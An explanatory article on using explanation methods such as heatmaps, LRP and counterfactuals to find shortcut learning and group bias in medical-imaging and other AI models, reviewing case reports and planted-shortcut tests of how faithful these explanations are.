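# Using explanations to find spurious correlations and bias in deployed AI systems and report them to developers

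## Shortcuts, bias and explanations in a system already in use

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects inputs with known answers and adjusts the model until its outputs match them. The developer then measures how often the model is right on further examples. This score measures only whether the answers are right, so a model can score well while relying on something unrelated to the task. It can also score well while making many more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools for displaying why a model gave a particular output, have proposed showing these reasons to users as a safeguard, so that they notice odd ones and tell the developer, who then corrects the model. The idea is most attractive once a system is in use, because thousands of people may then be looking at its outputs.

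### A model that reads the tag

A hypothetical model decides from knee X-rays whether a patient has arthritis. Its images come from a hospital with two X-ray rooms. The machine beside the orthopaedic clinic prints a small hospital tag in the corner of each image, and the machine in the emergency department does not. Most patients from the clinic have arthritis and most from the emergency department do not, so the tag is correlated with arthritis in this hospital's images. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar case.

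To see why testing misses the problem, suppose the developer holds back 1,000 images from the same hospital, 500 with arthritis and 500 without. The tag appears on 450 of the arthritic knees and 50 of the healthy ones. A model that answers "arthritis" whenever it finds a tag gets 900 of the 1,000 right. Another model, which examines the joint and ignores the tag, gets 850 right, so the developer picks the model that relies on the tag.

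A second hospital, whose machines print no tags, then buys the model. There it classifies every knee as healthy, so it misses every arthritic one. On another 500 arthritic and 500 healthy knees, it gets 500 right, which is no better than chance. The rival model would still have got about 850 right.

Real models usually use both good and bad clues, so the collapse is less dramatic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new images from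 the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by which of the two institutions they came from scored 0.861, so the model may have reached 0.931 partly by recognizing the institution.

In a follow-up experiment, they built training sets with the same total amount of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 in the developer's own test and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 in the developer's own test and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the direction is clear. When the hospital was a stronger clue to pneumonia, the model scored higher in the developer's own test and lower elsewhere.

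Testing on outside data is the obvious remedy, but developers often skip it. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of models that predict knee deterioration. All but one trained on the same public dataset, and only 27% tested on outside data. The median AUC was 0.81 on internal data and 0.75 on external data. Patients and machines also differ between hospitals in many other ways, so a drop of that size does not prove that the models rely on tags.

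### Spurious correlations, shortcuts, group bias and proxies

The link between tag and arthritis is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link in the training data between an input feature and the answer that has no real bearing on the task and may not hold in other data. A *shortcut* is a model's reliance on such a link. The rival model above could have trained on the same images without coming to rely on the tag.

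The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies two origins of spurious correlations. Some come from how people gathered the data, as with the tag. Others exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so a model meant to recognise the bird can often be right by recognising the lake. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because the model receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a knee arthritic. Training also tends to favour whichever clue is easier to learn or less noisy.

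The distinction between spurious and useful correlations is less settled than the definition suggests. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. The papers' reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is one a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the most common of these criteria, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

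The disagreement matters for collecting reports from users. A doctor looking at a heatmap can judge whether a feature is relevant, or whether a colleague would use it, but she can't see whether it will fail at another hospital. A feature she would reject may still work elsewhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and because hospitals everywhere use tubes, it could also pass a test at another hospital. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

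*Group bias* means systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another. It can occur together with a shortcut. Suppose that half of the 500 arthritic patients in the first hospital's test are women, and that women more often come in through the emergency department, where the machine prints no tag. Of the 50 arthritic knees without a tag, 40 belong to women and 10 to men. The tag-reader then misses 40 of 250 women (16%) and 10 of 250 men (4%). If the 50 had been split evenly, it would have missed 10% of each group, with the same shortcut and the same 90% overall score.

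Group bias can also occur without a shortcut. Dargan (2023), in *DL Models Show Bias in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*, reports on a model that Bardia Khosravi and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic built to grade knee X-rays. It performed very well overall but favoured men in four of the five grades of severity, although the data held considerably more women. Khosravi's explanation was that the features the model extracts vary more widely within some groups, and that it does worse on those groups. This explanation involves no tag that a heatmap could highlight. Gaps like this can be large. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, for a model trained on both images and text, the difference between women and men in missed diagnoses exceeded 5% for 31 of 48 X-ray findings and reached 24.1% for one. A user who sees one case at a time cannot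 measure such a gap, because that requires comparing rates across many patients.

A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Deleting a sensitive field seldom prevents bias because the model can still use proxies for it. A knee model may have no input called "sex" and still respond to it through the shape of the bone. *ShortKit-ML*, a paper on software for finding shortcuts in medical images, notes that demographic attributes can be recovered from the internal representations of radiology models. The target a model learns to predict can also be a proxy. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites work on an algorithm for allocating health resources, where using health costs as the measure of success may put Black patients at a disadvantage. An explanation of which inputs mattered would be a poor way to catch this problem,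 because every input could look reasonable even though the target was wrong.

### What the viewer of an explanation sees

The most common kind of explanation is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input counted towards the output. For a knee X-ray, the viewer gets a heatmap that shows the knee in grey, with bright colour over the pixels that mattered. One simple method calculates how much a very small change to each pixel would change the model's score. The tag-reader's heatmap should highlight the tag. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* shows a real example, a chest X-ray from a Covid-19 patient where the heatmap highlights the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a prompt with some of its words highlighted.

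A *concept-based explanation* shows how much a human-named idea affects the output. Someone first chooses the concepts, say "bone spurs", "narrowed joint" and "hospital tag", and collects example images of each. The method finds the pattern of internal activity that separates those examples from other images, then measures how strongly the arthritis score responds to that pattern. The viewer sees a bar chart with one bar per chosen concept, so the hospital tag doesn't appear if nobody thought to include it.

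*Ranking of influential training examples* estimates how much the model's error on a given X-ray would change if each training image had been given slightly more weight, and lists the training images with the largest effect. The viewer sees the patient's knee next to a row of other people's knees. The viewer has to notice that the listed images all carry the tag, a pattern that will appear only if the patient's own image carries one too.

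A *counterfactual explanation* shows how the output would change if a given input were different. Here the viewer sees the same knee twice, once with the tag and once with the tag painted out, and the answer changes from "arthritis" to "healthy". With a chatbot that screens job applications, the pair might be the same CV under two names. This kind of explanation comes closest to an experiment, provided somebody picks the right thing to change.

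Another kind of explanation is the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked about the knee, a chatbot that accepts images might write that the joint space has narrowed on the inner side and that bone spurs are present, and conclude that the patient has arthritis. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read because it is ordinary prose, but it doesn't necessarily list what the answer depended on.

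That last problem applies to every kind of explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what drove the output and *plausible* if it sounds sensible, and it can be either one without the other. A heatmap that highlights the joint when the model is using the tag is plausible but unfaithful, and it will reassure everyone who sees it. A heatmap that highlights the tag when the model does not use it is a *false alarm*. This kind of safeguard needs explanations that are faithful but look wrong. A developer who chose explanation methods by asking users which they found most convincing would select against them.

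Viewers can judge at a glance whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful to the model takes a test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that their models were using the side-markers on chest X-rays, so they swapped the markers between a Covid-positive and a Covid-negative image. The marker more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Ordinary users of a hospital product generally cannot run such a test.

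### From noticing to checking

For an explanation to lead to a better model, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices. A radiographer, a doctor or a patient sees that the heat lies on the tag and takes it for a fault rather than a quirk of the display.
2. That person reports it, and the report reaches the developer, perhaps by way of the hospital's IT department or a regulator.
3. The developer diagnoses the fault: confirms that the model relies on the tag, or finds a false alarm, and works out how the tag came to predict arthritis.
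4. The developer corrects the model, for instance by masking the corners of the images or by adding arthritic knees without tags, and retrains it.
5. The developer or an outside reviewer checks the correction, on images from hospitals that supplied no training data and separately for each group of patients.

The third step often needs knowledge from outside the developer's team. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy. They learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted. A technician on site might have been able to explain this quickly. The fifth step is needed because a model that loses one clue can pick up another. When the same researchers trained a model to recognise the institution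 itself, the metal marker in the corner of the image was a strong clue. But on average, 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so masking the marker would have left most of the problem in place.

After deployment, new data arrives from places the developer never sampled, so a shortcut that was invisible in testing starts to produce errors that people can see. Far more people are also looking. If each user who sees the telltale heatmap has a one-in-a-hundred chance of recognising it, and 200 users see it independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 87%. This figure depends heavily on the users being independent. If the tag is so familiar that everyone overlooks it, 200 users are little more likely to spot the problem than one. More users also produce more false alarms, which somebody has to sort through.

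Access to the system and its data is more limited after release. Before release, a reviewer inside the company can test any concept, alter any image and search the training data. After release, a user sees only the output and any explanation the product displays. The developer still has the model but may not have the patient's image, because the hospital may be unable to share it.

The whole sequence succeeds less often than any single step. If each of the five steps succeeds four times out of five, the sequence succeeds about one time in three, and if each succeeds half the time, it succeeds one time in 32. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves a specified decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people deciding with AI help, in which adding explanations brought no significant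 improvement. That result doesn't settle whether explanations help users recognize a broken model, which is a different task from making a good decision about one patient. The value of a safeguard built on users' reports depends on how often each of the five steps succeeds, and for which kinds of fault.

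## Case reports in which an explanation exposed a shortcut

Much of the optimism about users noticing faults comes from a few cases in which someone saw something odd in an explanation and it turned out to reflect a real fault. Researchers often call such a fault a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in Berlin that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. A 1907 investigation showed that Hans was getting his answers from the examiner's body language.

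### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories such as "horse" and "car". One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both scored very well on the test images. For horses, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag.

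The researchers drew these heatmaps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. Instead of testing tiny changes to pixels, as the simple method for the knee X-ray does, LRP divides up the score itself, working backwards through the model one layer at a time. Suppose the "horse" score is 10, of which 8 came from a unit that responds to tags and 2 from a unit that responds to manes. LRP gives those units a relevance of 8 and 2. It then shares out each unit's relevance among the pixels below, in proportion to what they contributed. If one corner pixel supplied three quarters of the tag unit's input and its neighbour supplied the rest, they get 6 and 2. Two pixels on the horse's neck supplied the mane unit equally and get 1 each. The four pixels add up to 10 again. In general,

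R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it, and the sum over k adds up the contributions of all the units in that layer. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, compare this to electric current at a junction, where everything that flows in must flow out.

The fact that LRP's values add up to the model's score does not prove that the tag mattered, because another rule would divide the score differently. The same concern applies to a 2026 re-test of watermark heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" answer and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".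 These results are good evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, and they don't depend on trusting LRP.

Going through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the same paper introduced *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy. The software computes a heatmap for every image in a category and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then links heatmaps that resemble each other and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. To decide how many groups there are, it calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the pattern of links. If 1,000 heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap a little, so the first four are small rather than zero, and the jump to the fifth suggests four groups. A person can then look at a few examples from each group instead of all 1,000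 heatmaps.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse images into four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. In two others, they highlighted the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. In the fourth, they highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. Viewers have to judge for themselves whether relying on the hurdles is a fault.

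SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software had padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

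These viewers were specialists in explanation methods. They don't seem to have suspected the tag or the padding beforehand, so of these cases, this one best supports the claim that explanations can reveal something new. Both classifiers were research models on a public benchmark, so the case is weak evidence about products in use.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature one weight. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules, one of which assigned pneumonia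 patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, points out that doctors consider these patients to be at very high risk, so anyone with medical knowledge could see that the rule was backwards. He credits the discovery to the rule being readable, and no heatmap or special software was involved.

The pattern in the records was real. Asthmatics tend to seek care sooner, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that 20% of asthmatics would die at home but only 5% die after intensive care. For asthmatics, the records contain only the 5% rate. A model that predicts 5% is right as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics this way, but if a hospital uses the prediction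 to send them home, 20% of them will die.

Testing at a second hospital would probably not have caught this, since doctors there would also rush asthmatics into intensive care. The correlation stops holding when doctors change treatment because of it. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana adds that the same model would be fine for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care, but would need repair before being used to guide treatment. Someone reading the model's explanation therefore has to know what the model is for as well as how it works.

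The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern, since the rule learner had. They knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

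Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a more accurate kind of readable model. It calculates a risk score as

score = baseline + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. This model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, few enough for an expert to go through. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is much harder to interpret. The asthma pattern appeared again. A user can repair it by deleting the term or redrawing the curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, patterns the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is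 again the cause, but say this needs investigation.

The confirmation here is weaker than for the horse tag. Nobody can ethically withhold care from asthmatics to see whether they die more often. Finding the pattern in several models only shows that it is in the records, and the idea that intensive care caused it rests on what doctors know about hospital practice. Nobody looked inside the neural networks to check whether they had learned the pattern either. It is plausible that they had, but the explanation that revealed it came from a different model.

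### The COVID-19 detectors

By 2020, researchers had good reason to expect shortcuts in chest X-rays, partly because of the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Many early COVID-19 detectors also used one collection of images for patients with the disease and another for patients without it, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee therefore suspected shortcuts before they looked at any heatmaps.

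DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working on doctorates in computer science, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their detectors, without the trained models, so the two students built a representative detector and hundreds of variants. They trained the main version on the same kinds of data as the published detectors, using 408 Covid-positive X-rays from an online collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They trained another version on X-rays from one region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts.

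Both versions had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other version's sources. They lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so differences in how the collections defined a case do not explain it.

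The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. In one Covid-positive X-ray, the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm.

A heatmap shows which pixels are important but may not show what about them mattered. To get a fuller list of candidate features, the researchers trained *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated. They trained these to turn Covid-negative X-rays into convincing Covid-positive ones, and the reverse. To discourage needless changes, they also trained the networks so that an image converted there and back would match the original. The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which is genuine medical evidence, but they often also had different markers, annotations and brightness at the borders.

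These changes show how the two collections differ, but a detector might not use all of the differences. The researchers therefore ran the detectors on the converted images. The detectors reliably assigned the images to the class they had been converted to resemble, so the changes as a group covered most of what the detectors used. To find out whether a particular feature mattered, the researchers still had to edit it alone.

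In the pair of images that the paper shows, the marker swap described earlier raised the negative patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. The positive patient's odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, so the model would still have classified that image as positive. The shoulders also sat higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, its odds rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. In each of these tests, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

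The study gives a reason to use explanations even where outside data is available. A model can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in images from other hospitals too. If either is linked to COVID-19 at those hospitals, a test on their data can miss the shortcut, much as with the chest tubes in the pneumonia study.

The researchers' own computer science school at the University of Washington reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one published detector, COVID-Net (Allen School, 2021). It was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research, and DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

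Another group tested three published detectors, including COVID-Net. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes a clinical review of 500 heatmaps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in the lungs that are typical of COVID-19. The detectors also did clearly worse on images from outside sources. The two groups used different heatmap methods and reached much the same conclusion.

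### Models trained without labels

Many newer systems start from a *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Its makers usually train it without labels such as "Covid" or "truck", for example by having it match images with their captions. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a developer can train a small classifier on these lists. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, looked for shortcuts in such models. Three of the six authors also worked on the horse-tag paper.

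The 2024 preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* explains the similarity of two images, because a model trained without labels has no "horse" score to divide among the pixels. The similarity score comes from multiplying the model's lists of numbers for the two images, entry by entry, and adding up the results. An extension of layer-wise relevance propagation then divides this score among pairs of regions, one from each image, and draws lines connecting the regions in the pairs that contributed most. In PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, the lines between two Covid-positive X-rays connected pieces of text printed on them.

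The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, using images from the same American and online sources as the DeGrave study. It averaged 88.6% accuracy across positive and negative patients. It classified every American image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from the online collection, or 10 of just 25. This pattern fits a model that relies on text, since positive and negative images in that collection can carry similar annotations.

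The evidence is stronger for CLIP, the general image model that PubMedCLIP descends from. In the explanation for two pictures of garbage trucks, the lines between the pictures ran to a logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate on the original photographs and 80.5% accurate after the researchers added a logo to every image. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%. The researchers had a hint of what to look for, because earlier work had found that ordinary models trained on labelled images also used logos to recognise garbage trucks.

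Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. Much of its response came from the defects, but some came from fine pixel-level noise in the background. To imitate a change after deployment, they shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out this noise. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input images largely fixed the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported similar behaviour in every defect detector it studied, at least in some cases.

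The foundation models were publicly available for others to build on, but the researchers simulated the classifiers and the change of software. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from an institute some of the researchers belong to, calls such models a single point of failure because every system built on one can inherit its shortcuts. But one discovery could also help many systems at once if it reaches the makers of the foundation model.

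### Successes without a count of failures

We can't tell from these cases how often people who look at explanations miss a shortcut. If 50 teams studied heatmaps of their models, and three found a shortcut and published, ten overlooked one, and 37 had nothing to find, a reader of the journals would see only the three successes. The reader would see the same three if no team had overlooked anything. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* tabulates shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to language models, but a longer list of discoveries still doesn't show how often shortcuts are missed.

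In these cases, the first examination missed a few shortcuts, which somebody found only by looking again with a better tool. Specialists went through heatmaps for 20 categories without seeing the aeroplane padding. The 1990s pneumonia project found the asthma rule but not the similar patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Caruana asks which other bad patterns the rule learner missed, and nobody knows how many remain in models that experts have examined once.

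The viewers were also unusual. They were machine-learning researchers, some with medical training, or clinicians taking part in a study. Most could search the training data, edit images and rerun the model, and several already suspected what they would find. Even with these advantages, problems can be hard to see. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector may appear to work well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many images. A radiographer using a finished product sees one patient at a time. Testing whether radiographers would notice a fault requires an experiment that counts those who miss it as well as those who spot it. The study of a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies attempted this kind of count.

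The case reports are also biased toward shortcuts that sit in one place, such as tags, logos and markers, because a heatmap can point to them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that Covid-positive and Covid-negative images in a widely used public dataset differed in sharpness and contrast. It used models specially trained to detect such differences, so nobody had to read an explanation. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so it's hard to see what a heatmap could have highlighted.

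In some cases, other evidence revealed the problem first, or could have. The drop in performance at outside hospitals had already shown that something was wrong with the COVID-19 detectors, and a breakdown by source would have exposed the PubMedCLIP classifier's errors. Explanations helped identify the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. For the horse tag and the aeroplane padding, explanations also seem to have provided the first clue.

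One confirmed case, such as the horse tag, is enough to prove that detection is possible. The shortcuts also arose by accident, and Anders and colleagues argue that accidental shortcuts are harder to detect than ones an attacker plants, because they usually occur alongside genuine clues and influence the model less. A safeguard with many users may need only one of them to notice a shortcut, so it could work even if each user has a low chance of noticing.

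If each of 200 independent users has a one-in-a-hundred chance of noticing a shortcut, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 87%, as calculated earlier. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, that falls to about 2%. The horse tag case is compatible with either figure, so it doesn't show how low each user's chance is.

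## Tests of whether explanations show a shortcut planted on purpose

When researchers plant a shortcut in a model themselves, they know what a good explanation should show, so they can count failures as well as successes. In the simplest tests, software, rather than a person, compares the explanations with the known answer to check whether they contain the information at all. If they don't, people won't find the shortcut by examining the explanations more carefully.

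### A tag, some stripes and a blur

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2022, Adebayo and colleagues worked with X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to judge how mature the bones are, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand models sorted images into five stages, from infancy to after puberty. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one stage, pre-puberty.

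A model may ignore a planted cue, so the researchers measured its reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images that had no cue and that the model did not classify as pre-puberty, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to "pre-puberty" ÷ images tested

If 360 of 400 images switch, the score is 0.9. A model counted as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every stage. These cut-offs exclude models with scores in between, and many real models probably score in that range. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests on text classifiers for also planting only extreme shortcuts.

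The researchers then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for two unrelated photographs. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons, described here for the tag:

- *Known-signal detection* uses a tagged image and the model that relies on the tag. It compares the model's heatmap with an ideal one in which only the tag is bright, so a high value is good.
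- *Cause for concern* uses an untagged image and compares the heatmaps of the tag-reliant model and a clean model. A high value is bad, because someone who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- *False alarm* uses a tagged image and again compares the two models' heatmaps. A high value is bad here too, because the clean model then appears to rely on the tag. A variant compares the clean model's heatmap with the ideal one.

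They tested four heatmap methods. The gradient method measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative signals. The results for hand X-rays were:

| Method | Known tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Clean model against ideal, tag | Known blur |
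|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With the gradient method, the tag-reliant model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal, and the clean model's had 0.56. On the dog photographs the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the tag-reliant model and 0.76 for the clean one. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of whether the model relied on it.

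Guided backpropagation had the highest value in every column for the tag, including the columns where a high value is bad. Earlier research had found that methods of this type produce much the same picture even when the network's later layers change. A method this insensitive to the model will reliably highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it.

All four methods failed on the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yilun Zhou and others that reached the same conclusion about cues people can't easily see. Such cues are not rare. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that models can detect a patient's sex in chest X-rays and brain scans where people can't see it, and proposes using statistics over many heatmaps instead of inspecting them by eye.

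For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern values are only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own guide. The two models' heatmaps of untagged hands therefore looked rather different, which is mildly encouraging by the measure's logic. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these values that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

A difference between the two models' heatmaps wouldn't help a practitioner much, because she has only one model. If she had a clean copy to compare it with, she would use that instead. The heatmaps could also differ for reasons unrelated to the corner where the tag goes, and two clean models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. The conclusion is probably right, but it depends more on this argument than on the figures.

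The other kinds of explanation had a similar weakness. A concept-based method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarm on the clean model. When the researchers gave it only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test did not distinguish the tag-reliant model from the clean one. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested.

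Some explanations rank training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the tag-reliant model's top-ranked training images more often carried the tag and more often belonged to the same stage as the X-ray. Researchers usually take a matching stage as a sign that a ranking makes sense, so a reviewer who didn't already suspect the tag might trust the faulty model more.

Adebayo and colleagues advise using these methods to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, and their separate experiment with 200 people is consistent with this advice. The study is several years old and covers image models of modest size. Later research has strengthened the case against heatmaps but has also found partial workarounds.

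### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the false-alarm problem more directly. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to "dog". In the second, 50% of each had it, so it was no clue. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 models on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

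They measured how well the models told dogs from cats with AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the pneumonia studies. Models trained on the 80/20 version scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images with the 50/50 pattern, which shows they had learned the shortcut. They scored 0.86 on images without watermarks. This drop is smaller, presumably because the clue is missing from every image, whereas in the 50/50 test it misleads the model about half the dogs and half the cats. Models trained on the 50/50 version scored about 0.89 on all three tests.

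The researchers then explained each model's output on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They used five heatmap methods, including two variants of LRP, the method from the horse-tag study, and measured

relative importance = average importance of a watermark pixel ÷ average importance of any pixel

The watermark covers 1,983 of an image's 16,384 pixels, or 12%. A relative importance of 2 therefore means the watermark receives about 24% of the heatmap's total importance.

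The watermark stood out in the heatmaps of all the models. It should have stood out mainly in the 80/20 models if heatmaps showed what a model had learned. On watermarked cat images, the LRP-ε variant gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.97 in the 80/20 models, 1.76 in the 50/50 models, and 2.32 in models trained without watermarks. An edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model, scored 1.79.

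The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was linked to the answer, as in the 80/20 version but not the 50/50 one, explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly respond to whatever is visually prominent in the test image.

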